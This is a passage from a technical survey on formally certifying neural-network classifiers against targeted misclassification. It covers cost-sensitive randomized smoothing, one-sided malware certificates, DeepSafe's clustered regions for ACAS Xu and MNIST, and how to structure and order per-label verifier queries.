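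The certifier should therefore finalize the matrix and record the reasons for it before running the first query. Anyone who changes the matrix later should record why and which results they had already seen. A cell keeps its assigned cost even if its query fails. For certificates based on random sampling, choosing the targets after looking at the samples can also invalidate the stated confidence level.

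### A radius for each label

Wong and Kolter's bounds take too much computation for large networks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an input, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p_k be the probability that the original network assigns label k to a noisy copy. These probabilities are the smoothed classifier's scores, and they can't change abruptly because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have similar distributions.

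The certificate makes this precise. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. When the input moves by an L2 distance r, Φ⁻¹(p_k) changes by at most r/σ for each label k. The gap between the expected label e and a target t therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ, and the target can't catch up within the radius

r_t = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_e) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)].

For a set of targets, we use the largest p_t among them. If the set contains every wrong label, this gives the usual radius for full robustness. Removing labels from the set never makes the radius smaller.

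Suppose σ is 0.5, the expected label's probability is at least 0.80, the runner-up's is at most 0.15, and the harmful target's is at most 0.05. The corresponding values of Φ⁻¹ are 0.842, −1.036 and −1.645, so the radii are:

- Runner-up: 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.036) ≈ 0.47
- Harmful target: 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.645) ≈ 0.62

At a distance of 0.55, the smoothed classifier might predict the runner-up, but it can't predict the harmful target. The standard procedure would give a radius of 0.42, because it bounds only the expected label's probability and assumes that a single runner-up gets the remaining 0.20.

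The exact probabilities are unknown, so Xin and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They use a small first sample to pick the top label and a larger one to count how often each label occurs. If α is the permitted probability of error, they allot half of it to the lower bound for the top label and divide the other half among the upper bounds for the targets. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Their algorithm also computes the standard radius and returns the larger of the two. But the proof covers only the new radius, and the standard one relies on a less conservative bound for the top label. For the larger of the two, the same argument guarantees only that the error probability is at most 1.5α, so a user who needs α should run the algorithm with 2α/3.

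The certificate works for any network, but Xin and colleagues also train networks to get larger radii. Their method, Margin-CS, adds a penalty for correctly classified images whose radius is below a threshold. For classes with costly mistakes, it penalises each costly target separately, in proportion to its cost, and sets a higher threshold. They compared it with general smoothing methods and with versions of them that give the sensitive classes more weight in training. The table shows the share of images from the sensitive classes with a certified radius above 0.5. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes in the version used here, and HAM10k contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions.

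| Mistakes with a cost | Best general method | Best reweighted method | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: cat read as anything else | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10: cat read as bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10: cat read as dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Imagenette: petrol pump read as anything else | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet: street sign read as anything else | 70.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
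| ImageNet: traffic light read as anything else | 67.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| HAM10k: malignant and benign confused, costs 10 to 1 | 21.1% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

Reweighting alone achieves most of the gain when every mistake on cats counts, and Margin-CS adds more when the only mistake that counts is classifying a cat as a dog. Xin and colleagues compared Margin-CS with Zhang and Evans's older method on the cat-dog pair, at an L2 radius of 0.25. Margin-CS had a similar certified share (93.5% versus 92.4%) and higher overall accuracy (80.9% versus 61.2%). However, the older method's proofs don't depend on sampling.

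Protecting cats from misclassification increased errors on other classes. Margin-CS, set to penalize every mistake on cats, misclassified 11.1% of ordinary cat images, compared with 40.1% for a leading general method. But the share of dogs misclassified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, and fewer than half of the dogs still got the right label. This harm was not visible in overall accuracy, which was slightly higher than with the general method. On ImageNet, overall accuracy fell too. The network that protected street signs was 53.4% accurate, while the general methods reached between 54.4% and 58.5%.

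The skin-lesion result shows that a relative improvement may mean little. Margin-CS detected 41.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% for the best general method, so it still missed more than half of them even without an attack. The paper's description of the data lists dermatofibroma, a benign growth, as malignant and leaves out melanoma. This is probably a slip in the text, but a dermatologist checking the cost matrix would have caught it.

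### Certifying one direction only

If only one direction matters, we can choose a classifier that is easy to certify in that direction. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, do this for two classes, one of which is "sensitive", such as malware. In the simplest version, the network's score g is a convex function of the input, and the classifier reports malware when g is positive. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the score at x and its gradient there limit how fast g can drop. The classifier keeps reporting malware for every change smaller than

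r(x) = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖*

where the norm in the denominator depends on the distance. For L1 it is the largest single entry of the gradient, ignoring signs. With a score of 3 and a largest entry of 0.01, the radius is 300. The tangent gives no upper limit on g, so the same argument can't prove that a harmless file will stay harmless.

In the malware experiment, computing this radius took about 3 milliseconds per file, compared with almost two minutes for smoothing, and the L1 radii were about a hundred times larger than smoothing's. The result is also deterministic. A smoothed classifier votes over a finite random sample, so an attacker who can query it repeatedly will eventually get a wrong answer, even inside its certified radius.

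The experiment turned each file into an image with one pixel per byte, so a radius of 300 covers arbitrary changes to fewer than 300 bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues call this mainly illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions can change far more bytes. The task was also to recognise one family of malware within a malware collection, not to tell malware from harmless software. One-sided radii are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because lowering the threshold for reporting malware increases every radius, and a classifier that labels every file as malware has an infinite one. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that both classes had equal accuracy before comparing methods.

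Training can favour one direction of misclassification even when the certificate covers both. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smooth a malware detector by blanking out random groups of file features and adding noise to some of the others. They create extra training examples only from files that an initial detector labelled malicious, but their certificate applies to the majority vote, whichever label wins.

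Attackers can make large changes to malware as long as the program still works. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, therefore replace the radius with a region containing every program an attacker can reach with a given set of transformations. They use features that these transformations can only increase, such as the number of sections in the file, and a detector whose malware score never falls when a feature rises. A file that the detector flags therefore stays flagged however many of these transformations the attacker applies.

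This guarantee makes detectors worse at separating malicious files from harmless ones. Gimenez and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. With their 40 hand-picked features, an ordinary neural network did so 89.9% of the time, and one restricted in this way did so 69.0% of the time. For boosted decision trees, the figures were 92.3% and 76.2%. They also built ERDALT, a detector that learns from examples of attacks which combinations of features an attacker can't lower. It reached 93.0%, and eight attacks failed to disguise 96.0% of the malware samples, but it has no certificate against transformations missing from its examples. The certified detectors are limited too, because their 40 features are suitable only when the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. Someone who has the code could remove imported functions and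 lower the score.

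## Choosing the input regions: the DeepSafe procedure and its results

A cost matrix gives the target labels for each expected label. To turn them into queries, we also need input regions and a reason to believe that every input in each region should have the expected label. The proof covers almost nothing if a region is too small, but a region that is too large contains inputs that belong to another label, so some of its counterexamples are correct classifications.

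### One known input or many

The usual region is a ball around one test input with a known label, and the certifier picks the radius. Katz and colleagues did this for five arbitrary ACAS Xu inputs, at five L-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three were robust at every radius. The other two were robust at 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05. Katz and colleagues concluded that an acceptable radius has to be set separately for each input, but the method includes no way to choose it.

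The other extreme is a global guarantee that any two inputs within some small distance of each other get the same label. Gopinath and colleagues object that this is false wherever two labels legitimately meet, since two encounters on either side of the boundary between "weak left" and "strong left" can be arbitrarily close. Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting only how much the scores may change between nearby inputs. But their query needs two copies of the network, and they could prove the property only for small networks.

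DeepSafe, which Gopinath and colleagues posted in 2017 and published in 2018, groups known inputs that lie close together and share a label. It uses each group to choose a centre, a radius and an expected label. The result is still a ball around one point, so the verifier's task is the same as before, but the radius now has a basis in the data.

### Building the regions

The grouping uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with k random points as centres, then repeatedly assigns each input to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its group, until no input changes group. Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so a group can contain inputs with different labels. Gopinath and colleagues first run it with k set to the number of labels. They then rerun it inside each mixed group, with k set to the number of labels in that group, until every group has a single label.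 In their illustration, where points are marked as stars or circles, the first round gives two groups, and the finished clustering has three groups of stars and two of circles.

DeepSafe clusters every input whose correct label is known, including the validation and test data. If no such data is available, the DeepSafe paper suggests generating random inputs and labelling them with a trained network; a person then has to check the labels.

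Each cluster has a centre, the centroid, and a radius R, the distance from the centroid to the farthest member. The edge of a cluster may lie in a sparse area where another label is correct, so DeepSafe replaces R with r, the average distance of the members from the centroid. If four inputs lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, then R is 0.6 and r is 0.3, and the outermost input falls outside the region. If the members filled a five-dimensional ball evenly, r would be 5/6 of R, and the region would keep only (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, of the ball's volume. A cluster with one member has a radius of zero.

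Shrinking the clusters also makes those with different labels less likely to overlap, but it doesn't rule this out. Overlaps are worth checking for before running the solver, because if a "weak left" region and a "strong left" region share an input, the network can't satisfy both, so at least one of the two queries that compare these labels must have a counterexample.

DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by density, n/r for a cluster of n inputs, and drops the sparse ones. This measures inputs per unit of distance, not per unit of volume. A cluster of 100 inputs with r = 0.1 and a cluster of 1,000 inputs with r = 1 both have density 1,000, but in five dimensions the second ball has 100,000 times the volume, so its inputs are 10,000 times sparser. A certifier who wants the ranking to reflect how well the data cover a region should probably divide n by the volume instead of r.

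For each remaining cluster, Gopinath and colleagues run one pairwise Reluplex query per wrong label, starting with the label that comes closest to being chosen at the centroid. They also compute the range of each input within the cluster and pass it to the solver, which can then treat many ReLUs as linear. The query they print assumes that the network chooses the label with the highest score, but ACAS Xu chooses the lowest. They must have reversed the comparison for the experiment, because otherwise any correctly labelled input would have counted as a counterexample, and no query could have returned UNSAT.

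When a query returns SAT, somebody who knows the domain has to decide whether the input is really a mistake.

### The shared-label assumption

All of this depends on the hypothesis that every input within distance r of the centroid has the cluster's label as its true label. No verifier can check this, because the query doesn't include the true label. At one point Gopinath and colleagues mistakenly infer the hypothesis from a full set of UNSAT answers, but those answers concern only the labels the network assigns.

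The hypothesis can fail in two ways. Suppose the correct label for part of a "clear of conflict" region is really "weak left". If the network outputs "weak left" there, the verifier returns a counterexample, and an expert can recognise that the output was correct. If the network outputs "clear of conflict" there, the verifier returns UNSAT and the proof certifies the wrong label. The second case is worse because there is no counterexample for an expert to review. Gopinath and colleagues list both as threats to validity. They attribute the second to unrepresentative data, and they note that irrelevant input attributes can make distance a poor measure of which inputs should share a label.

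The ACAS Xu experiment was particularly vulnerable to the second kind of failure. Experts supplied a list of important values for each input dimension, and the researchers ran the network on every combination to obtain 2,662,704 labelled inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reports that the labels "were verified", but not by whom or against what. Unless that check was independent and thorough, the clusters record the labels the network already gives at the grid points, and an UNSAT answer shows that it gives the same labels between them. This is useful because a network can behave erratically between tested points, but a network that gave the same bad advice across a whole neighbourhood would still pass. Labels from the original lookup table would have made this a stronger test.

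### The ACAS Xu run

Gopinath and colleagues tested one of the 45 networks. Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input, averaging about 375 inputs each, and left 146 inputs on their own. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proven for all four wrong labels | 18 |
| Proven for some wrong labels, timeout on the rest | 9 |
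| Timeout on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |
| Total | 40 |

The 2017 text does not explain the four missing clusters. They may be a counting error, runs that crashed, or a category left out of the write-up. The share of clusters with a full proof is therefore 18 out of 40, or 45%, since quoting 18 out of 36 would assume that the missing four can be ignored.

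Label-by-label checking helped with the nine partly proven clusters, which a single verdict on full robustness would have recorded as timeouts. Unfortunately, Gopinath and colleagues don't name the labels they excluded. This matters because in a region where the right advice is "strong left", ruling out "strong right" is much more useful than ruling out "weak left". They also don't report which other labels they excluded in the six clusters with counterexamples, though they may well have excluded some.

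We also can't infer from these results how the network behaves elsewhere. Forty clusters are about 0.6% of the total, and they are the densest ones, where we expect a network to do best. At 12 hours each, running all 7,100 one after another could take almost ten years. The clusters are independent, so many machines could share the work.

When Gopinath and colleagues published DeepSafe at a conference in October 2018, their summary reported "many" safe regions. The same month, Păsăreanu and colleagues gave a total of 177 for ACAS Xu, probably from the conference paper. Of these, 125 were proven for all labels and 52 for specific target labels, up from 18 and 9. But Păsăreanu and colleagues don't mention how many regions Gopinath's team tried, how many had counterexamples or how many timed out, so we can't tell whether the success rate rose or the team just checked more clusters.

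DeepSafe gives an example of a proven region. Its centroid, in normalised units, is (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), and every input within an L1 distance of 0.28 of it gets "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues reached an L-infinity radius of 0.1 around single inputs. If both papers scale the inputs in the same way, the L1 ball has only about 1.4 times the volume of the L-infinity box, despite its much larger radius, because an L1 ball is narrow everywhere except along the axes.

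The 2017 text wrongly describes the network as having 8 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs per layer, or 2,400 in total. Păsăreanu and colleagues give 6 hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total, as Katz and colleagues did. Two recent papers that use the same networks, *Prophecy* (2025) and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), also give these figures, with 50 ReLUs in each layer. The error may come from the introduction to the Reluplex paper, where the networks "have 8 layers and 300 ReLU nodes each". That count includes the input and output layers, and "each" refers to each network, not to each layer. A reader who relied on the wrong figure when using the DeepSafe results to judge how large a network Reluplex could handle in 2017 would overestimate the number of ReLUs eightfold.

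### How much of each cluster the proofs cover

Gopinath and colleagues clustered the ACAS Xu inputs by L2 distance, so r is an average L2 distance. Reluplex accepts only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, which can describe an L1 ball but not an L2 ball. They therefore used Reluplex to check the L1 ball with the same radius r.

To justify the switch, they state that

‖x − cen‖₁ ≤ ‖x − cen‖₂

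which is backwards, as the two-pixel example from the background section shows (0.7 for L1, 0.5 for L2). If the printed inequality were true, the L1 ball would contain the L2 ball, and a counterexample might lie outside the cluster. In fact the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, so their conclusion is correct after all: every counterexample belongs to the cluster, but a proof covers only part of it.

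They acknowledge the second half of this without estimating how large the part is. The volumes in five dimensions are:

- L1 ball: (2r)⁵/5! = 32r⁵/120 = 4r⁵/15 ≈ 0.27r⁵
- L2 ball: π^(5/2) r⁵/Γ(7/2) = 8π²r⁵/15 ≈ 5.26r⁵

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Dividing the first volume by the second gives 1/(2π²), or about 0.051, so each of the 18 "safe" clusters has a proof for about 5% of its volume. If the inputs were evenly spread, the proof would cover nearer 2% of the volume of the original cluster of radius R.

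The missing 95% matters because real encounters usually differ in several ways at once, such as distance, angle and speed, and so tend to lie in the directions the proof covers worst. The proof extends to the full distance r when only one input changes, but only to an L2 distance of r/√5, or about 0.45r, when all five change by the same amount. Stated as an L2 guarantee, the result therefore holds only for a radius of about 0.45r.

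The best repair is a verifier that supports L2 directly, as Gopinath and colleagues suggest. With a solver limited to linear constraints, we can enlarge the L1 ball to radius √5·r, about 2.24r, so that it contains the whole L2 ball. An UNSAT result then covers the entire cluster. The enlarged ball has 2.8 times the cluster's volume, so a counterexample may fall outside the cluster. We can check this by computing its L2 distance from the centroid. If it is outside, that query is unresolved for the cluster. Another option is to use the same shape for clustering and checking, such as the boxes used in some later collision-avoidance work. Whichever shape we choose, counting the known inputs in the region the verifier checked is useful, since those inputs are the evidence for the expected label.

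### Deciding whether a counterexample counts

For the six clusters with counterexamples, Gopinath and colleagues asked the network's developers which ones would be genuine errors. The developers answered that a valid counterexample should have the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Only the distance to the intruder and the angle at which it lies may differ. The researchers then repeated the query on two slices of each cluster:

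- On the centroid plane, the heading and speeds have the centroid's values, and the radius is still r.
- On the maximum plane, they have the combination that occurs most often in the cluster. If this plane is a distance d from the centroid plane, the radius is √(r² − d²), by Pythagoras's theorem.

The solver returned UNSAT for the slices of two of the six clusters and found a counterexample in at least one slice of each of the other four. The published examples include "strong left" where "strong right" was correct, the reverse, and "strong right" where the aircraft was clear of conflict. The experts confirmed that these were valid but described them as short-range or borderline cases, not interesting or crucial enough to worry about.

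For the two UNSAT clusters, the recheck established only that the network assigns no wrong label on two particular slices. These clusters are not safe in the sense of the other 18, because their original counterexamples still exist and a two-dimensional slice has no volume in a five-dimensional region. The first slice also does not match the criterion, because a centroid is an average, and its heading and speeds need not be those of any known input. Only the maximum plane is sure to contain values that occur in the cluster.

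The search on the maximum plane also extends further than the first query did. If r = 1 and d = 0.6, the L2 cluster has a radius of 0.8 on that plane, by Pythagoras, but the L1 ball of the first query extends to 0.4 there at most. The wider search is legitimate because it stays inside the L2 cluster, and it can find counterexamples that the first query missed. But Gopinath and colleagues ran it only on clusters that had already failed. It might also have found counterexamples in the 18 clusters they call safe.

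As with the cost matrix, it is better to define realistic inputs before the first query and then include that definition in every query. If turning hard left instead of hard right has a high cost in the matrix, a borderline example of that error is still a violation, though the report can add that the experts thought it unimportant.

Expert review can also show that the region was poorly chosen. If the experts decide that the network was right about a counterexample, the region contains inputs with a different true label, and its other results need to be reviewed. A proof that the network never advises "strong right" in that region remains true, but it isn't reassuring if "strong right" is the correct advice for part of the region.

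### Ten clusters of handwritten digits

On MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues clustered the training images by L1 distance because L2 distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. This choice also helped by giving the clusters the same shape as the queries. In 784 dimensions, an L1 ball fills less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the L2 ball with the same radius. The clustering produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image, averaging about 13 images each, and left 3,029 images on their own.

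They ran Reluplex on the ten densest clusters, again for up to 12 hours each. With nine wrong labels per cluster there were 90 queries, and 88 of them produced counterexamples. The other two queries were in the two densest clusters, and both tested the label with the lowest score at the centroid.

Gopinath and colleagues don't state the results of those two queries. Each cluster has one targeted guarantee if Reluplex returned UNSAT, and none if it timed out. Their abstract mentions regions that are safe only for specific labels, but this doesn't settle the question, because the nine ACAS Xu clusters are enough to make that statement true. Without the solver's answer, both queries have to be counted as unresolved.

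The labels here came from the dataset rather than from the network, so the circularity of the ACAS Xu experiment doesn't arise. Counterexamples were also easier to review, because the researchers turned them into images and looked at them. The published ones are images of a 1 that the network classifies as an 8, a 4 and a 3. Since the queries were pairwise, the 88 answers are not necessarily all misclassifications as the target label.

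Gopinath and colleagues found the result unsurprising, given how easily attacks fool MNIST networks. Large regions may also have contributed. They don't report the radii, but the L1 distance between a digit and the average of a dozen similar ones adds up differences over hundreds of pixels. With a radius of 20, for example, an attacker could turn 20 pixels from black to white, which is enough to draw a new stroke. Some inputs in such a region might no longer show the original digit, in which case the shared-label assumption would also fail.

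### Letting the verifier find the radius

*Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, turns DeepSafe into practical advice for safety engineers. It is part of the SAFE-SCAD guidance on the University of York's website, and Pasareanu is one of DeepSafe's four authors. The running example is a classifier that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. Verifying targeted robustness could prove that no input within a given distance of a fast driver's input is labelled "slow", which they call the worst-case prediction. For a car that is about to hand control back to the driver, reading a slow driver as fast seems more dangerous, so an engineer adapting the example should use a cost matrix to choose which misclassification to rule out.

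The main change from the 2017 procedure is how the radius is chosen. DeepSafe takes r from the data and checks whether the property holds there. Grese and Pasareanu keep the centroid but use a verifier such as Marabou to search for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and derive a "verified radius" from it. A binary search is enough. If 0.025 returns UNSAT and 0.05 returns SAT, the next value to try is between them. We can run the search separately for each target label, which gives each label its own radius.

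This makes better use of the solver, because a cluster that fails at radius r may still be verified at r/2, where the original procedure would record only a counterexample. But the verified radius measures how stable the network is and can grow beyond the inputs that justified the expected label, so it would be sensible to cap it at r. Grese and Pasareanu expect these regions to be larger than balls around single inputs, because they come from clusters of several inputs, but they present this as an intuition and give no measurements.

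They also recommend varying one input at a time, searching upwards and downwards separately. The smallest change that alters the prediction shows how sensitive the network is to that input in that direction. This is useful to know before choosing regions, because a ball gives equal weight to a unit of change in speed and a unit of change in angle. If the network is far more sensitive to one than to the other, a box with a different width for each input may fit better.

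Finally, Grese and Pasareanu suggest storing the proven regions and using them as guards while the system runs. For each new input, the guard computes the distance to the stored centroids and checks whether any region contains the input. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose the same thing, with a fail-safe action for inputs outside every region. For a partly proven region, the guard has to store the excluded labels along with the centroid and radius, because the proof shows only that the network won't output any of those labels there. The guard also has to use the same distance metric as the proof. If it used L2 distance with the ACAS Xu radii, it would accept inputs from the 95% of each cluster that Reluplex never checked.

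## Running the checks label by label

Once we have chosen the regions and target labels, we can run the queries. Starting with a network small enough to solve by hand lets us compare a verifier's bounds with the true answer for every label.

### A network with five labels

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It scores five labels:

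- A = h₁ + h₂ + 1
- B = h₁
- C = 2h₂ + 0.5
- D = 3h₂ + 0.8
- E = 3h₂ + 0.3

The region is the whole square of possible inputs, and the expected label is A. Because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ always equals x₁ + x₂ and ranges from 0 to 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so h₂ can be active or inactive and ranges from 0 to 1.

The first label to check is B. A's lowest score is 1, at (0, 0), and B's highest score is 2, at (1, 1). The two ranges overlap, so comparing them can't exclude B. A better verifier wouldn't help, because both figures are exact. The comparison fails because they come from different inputs. If we subtract the scores before bounding anything, h₁ cancels and A − B = h₂ + 1. This is at least 1 everywhere, so A always scores higher than B.

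For C, subtracting is not enough. The margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, and the ranges of h₁ and h₂ only guarantee 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. A linear bound does better. Between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this gives a margin of at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which is never negative but is zero at (0, 0). C can't beat A, but we still haven't ruled out a tie. Splitting on h₂ settles it:

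- If h₂ is inactive, it is 0, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5.
- If h₂ is active, it is x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 2x₂ + 0.5.

Both are at least 0.5, so A always beats C.

The same split doesn't certify D. With h₂ inactive, A's score exceeds D's by at least 0.2. With h₂ active, the margin is −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.2, which falls to −0.8 at (1, 0). The scores there are A 3, B 1, C 2.5, D 3.8 and E 3.3, so the network predicts D and the guarantee for D is violated.

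E also scores higher than A at (1, 0), so the pairwise guarantee for E fails too. But D − E is 0.5 at every input, so the network never predicts E. The exclusion query for E returns UNSAT, and the verifier can prove this without splitting. Exclusion is also easier to prove for C, since D − C = h₂ + 0.3 is always positive, but it is a weaker guarantee than the one we got from the split.

The table shows how the bounds on A's margin improve with the method.

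| Target | Lowest A minus highest target | Margin from ranges of h₁ and h₂ | Margin from linear bounds | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| E | −2.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

### Bounding the margin directly

The subtraction works in any network whose last layer is a weighted sum. If that layer turns the hidden values h into scores Wh + b, the margin is

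s_e − s_t = (W_e − W_t)·h + (b_e − b_t)

where W_e and W_t are the rows of W for the expected and target labels. The verifier replaces the last layer with this single row and bounds its output. Given a range for each hidden value, it uses the low end where the weight is positive and the high end where the weight is negative. Gowal and colleagues call this eliding the last layer, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still computes its interval bounds this way. In the interval example from the background section, where the margin was always 0.6, we had to cut the region in half to get a proof. With the last layer merged, the two copies of ReLU(x) cancel and the bound is 0.6 immediately.

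Exact bounds on the margins are enough to determine whether a classifier is fully robust. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that a continuous classifier always gives the expected label the highest score, without ties, if and only if the best possible lower bound on every margin is positive. Label B shows that even the best possible bounds on separate scores can't always determine this.

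In larger networks, the verifier also has to approximate the hidden layers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN proves that a function is positive on a box. It bounds each nonlinear step above and below with linear functions, then combines these bounds into one linear function of the input that never exceeds the original function. The minimum of this linear function over the box is easy to find, because each input takes its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest if the coefficient is negative.

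The verifier has some freedom in choosing these linear functions. B's margin contains +h₂, so the verifier needs a line below the ReLU, and α(x₁ − x₂) works for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the guaranteed margin is 1, but with α = 1 it is 0, which doesn't rule out a tie. α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes to raise the bound, and the best slope for one target label may give a poor bound for another.

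*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) points out that a bound that isn't positive may be a false alarm. For D, the linear bound is 2x₂ − 0.8, which is lowest along the whole bottom edge of the square. The point (1, 0) on that edge is a real counterexample, but at (0, 0), A beats D by 0.2. A verifier therefore has to run the network on a candidate counterexample before reporting it.

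If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it uses branch and bound. For C we split on a ReLU, but cutting the square at x₁ = 0.5 also works and guarantees margins of 1/6 on one half and 1/3 on the other. According to Li and colleagues, a GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

### What separate score bounds cost

Wang and colleagues check only one target label, but their test still compares the true label's lowest score with the target's highest. Their tool, ViTaX, explains a classification by finding pixels that can change without the target's score reaching the true label's. It ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the target's score at the original image. It then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change at once without the test failing. A binary search for this run takes about ten solver calls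 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

The solver first computes a joint set of possible scores, which records how the scores move together. Wang and colleagues then project this set onto one interval per label, which discards that information. Losing it makes a large difference on the five-label network. Suppose the original input is (0.5, 0.5), each input can change by up to 0.5, and x₁ is ranked first. Either input could be, since both affect B's score equally. When only x₁ changes, A's score can fall to 1.5 and B's can rise to 1.5, so the test fails and the method returns an empty set.

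In this example A beats B by at least 1 on the whole square, so the empty set is due to the test, although Wang and colleagues write that an empty set arises only when the network isn't robust. Checking the margin before the projection would let both inputs change.

ViTaX took an average of 12 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 700 seconds for VeriX, an earlier tool that considers all wrong labels. On German traffic signs, the times were 47 and 1,536 seconds. Having a single target doesn't account for the whole difference, because ViTaX's binary search also reduces the number of solver calls. The MNIST explanations contained 121 pixels on average. A larger set is better for a certificate, because a proof about 121 pixels doesn't cover attacks that also change any of the other 663. Wang and colleagues count small sets as an advantage because they are easier to read.

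### One query for all labels or one for each

We can put all the wrong labels into one joint query or send the verifier a separate query for each. The annual competition requires the joint form. Ladner and colleagues report that each robustness problem over a box had to ask whether any of the other classes could win. For the five-label network, the two forms look like this in VNN-LIB:

```
; Y[0,0] is A, Y[0,1] is B, and so on

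; joint query
(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,3] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,4] Y[0,0])))

; separate query for C
(assert (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0]))
```

For verifiers that accept only one output, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests adding the condition to the network as extra layers. Here a linear layer would compute B − A, C − A, D − A and E − A, and a second layer would output the largest. A wins everywhere if that output is always negative.

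An UNSAT answer to the joint query proves every pairwise guarantee, so we can complete the label-by-label report from it. If the verifier instead returns a counterexample, such as (1, 0) for our network, we can run the network there and learn that D scores highest and that E also outscores A, but not whether B or C can outscore A elsewhere. We learn even less from a timeout, because the verifier reports a single "unknown" even if it has ruled out three of the four labels internally. The competition's scoring gives no credit for those three.

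Joint queries can save a lot of work. The ranges of the hidden neurons depend on the region and the network, not on the target label, so a joint query needs to compute them only once. It can also share splits between labels. With h₂ inactive, A's margins over B, C, D and E are at least 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so a single split proves that A beats all four on half of the square. Separate runs would each have to find that split again. The saving matters more when there are many labels. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark allows about 100 seconds per image on average, which is roughly one second for each of the 99 wrong labels.

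But a split that helps one label may be useless for another. B needs no split, and C needs one on h₂. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, choose splits by simulating a short list of candidates two levels deep. In the verifier Marabou, a split that settles *a* ReLUs on one side and *b* on the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Settling five on each side scores 2.3, while settling nine and one scores 0.8. This score doesn't depend on the target label. The α,β-CROWN version can also account for how much a neuron influences the quantity being bounded, so the best split may change with the label. Across the two verifiers, looking ahead solved up to 57% more problems.

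A reasonable compromise is to try a joint query first, with a short time limit, then run separate queries if it doesn't return UNSAT. The joint query should contain only the labels that the cost matrix forbids. Otherwise the verifier may find a green light classified as yellow, an error the matrix allows, and stop before checking for red.

### Trying the likeliest violation first

If we run separate queries, we have to choose their order. DeepSafe started with the label that came closest to winning at the centre of the region. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, use linear bounds to estimate the range of every score over the whole region. They discard any target whose highest possible score is below the expected label's lowest, then query the rest in order of their highest possible score. The program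 moves on to the next label after a proof or an "unknown", and stops if it finds a counterexample.

Guo, Wan and colleagues, in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, published the following year, develop the same idea. They define the affinity between a target t and the expected label e as

affinity(t, e) = u_t − l_e if u_t ≥ l_e, and −∞ otherwise

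where u_t is the target's highest possible score and l_e is the expected label's lowest. Since l_e is the same for every target, sorting by affinity gives the same order as Wan and colleagues' method if the bounds are the same.

On the five-label network, the affinities are 2.8 for D, 2.3 for E, 1.5 for C and 1 for B. This order is sensible because it puts D, the only label the network can wrongly predict, first. But B stays on the list because affinity uses separate bounds on each label's score. Sorting by the lower bound on the margin would give the same order and remove B before the first query.

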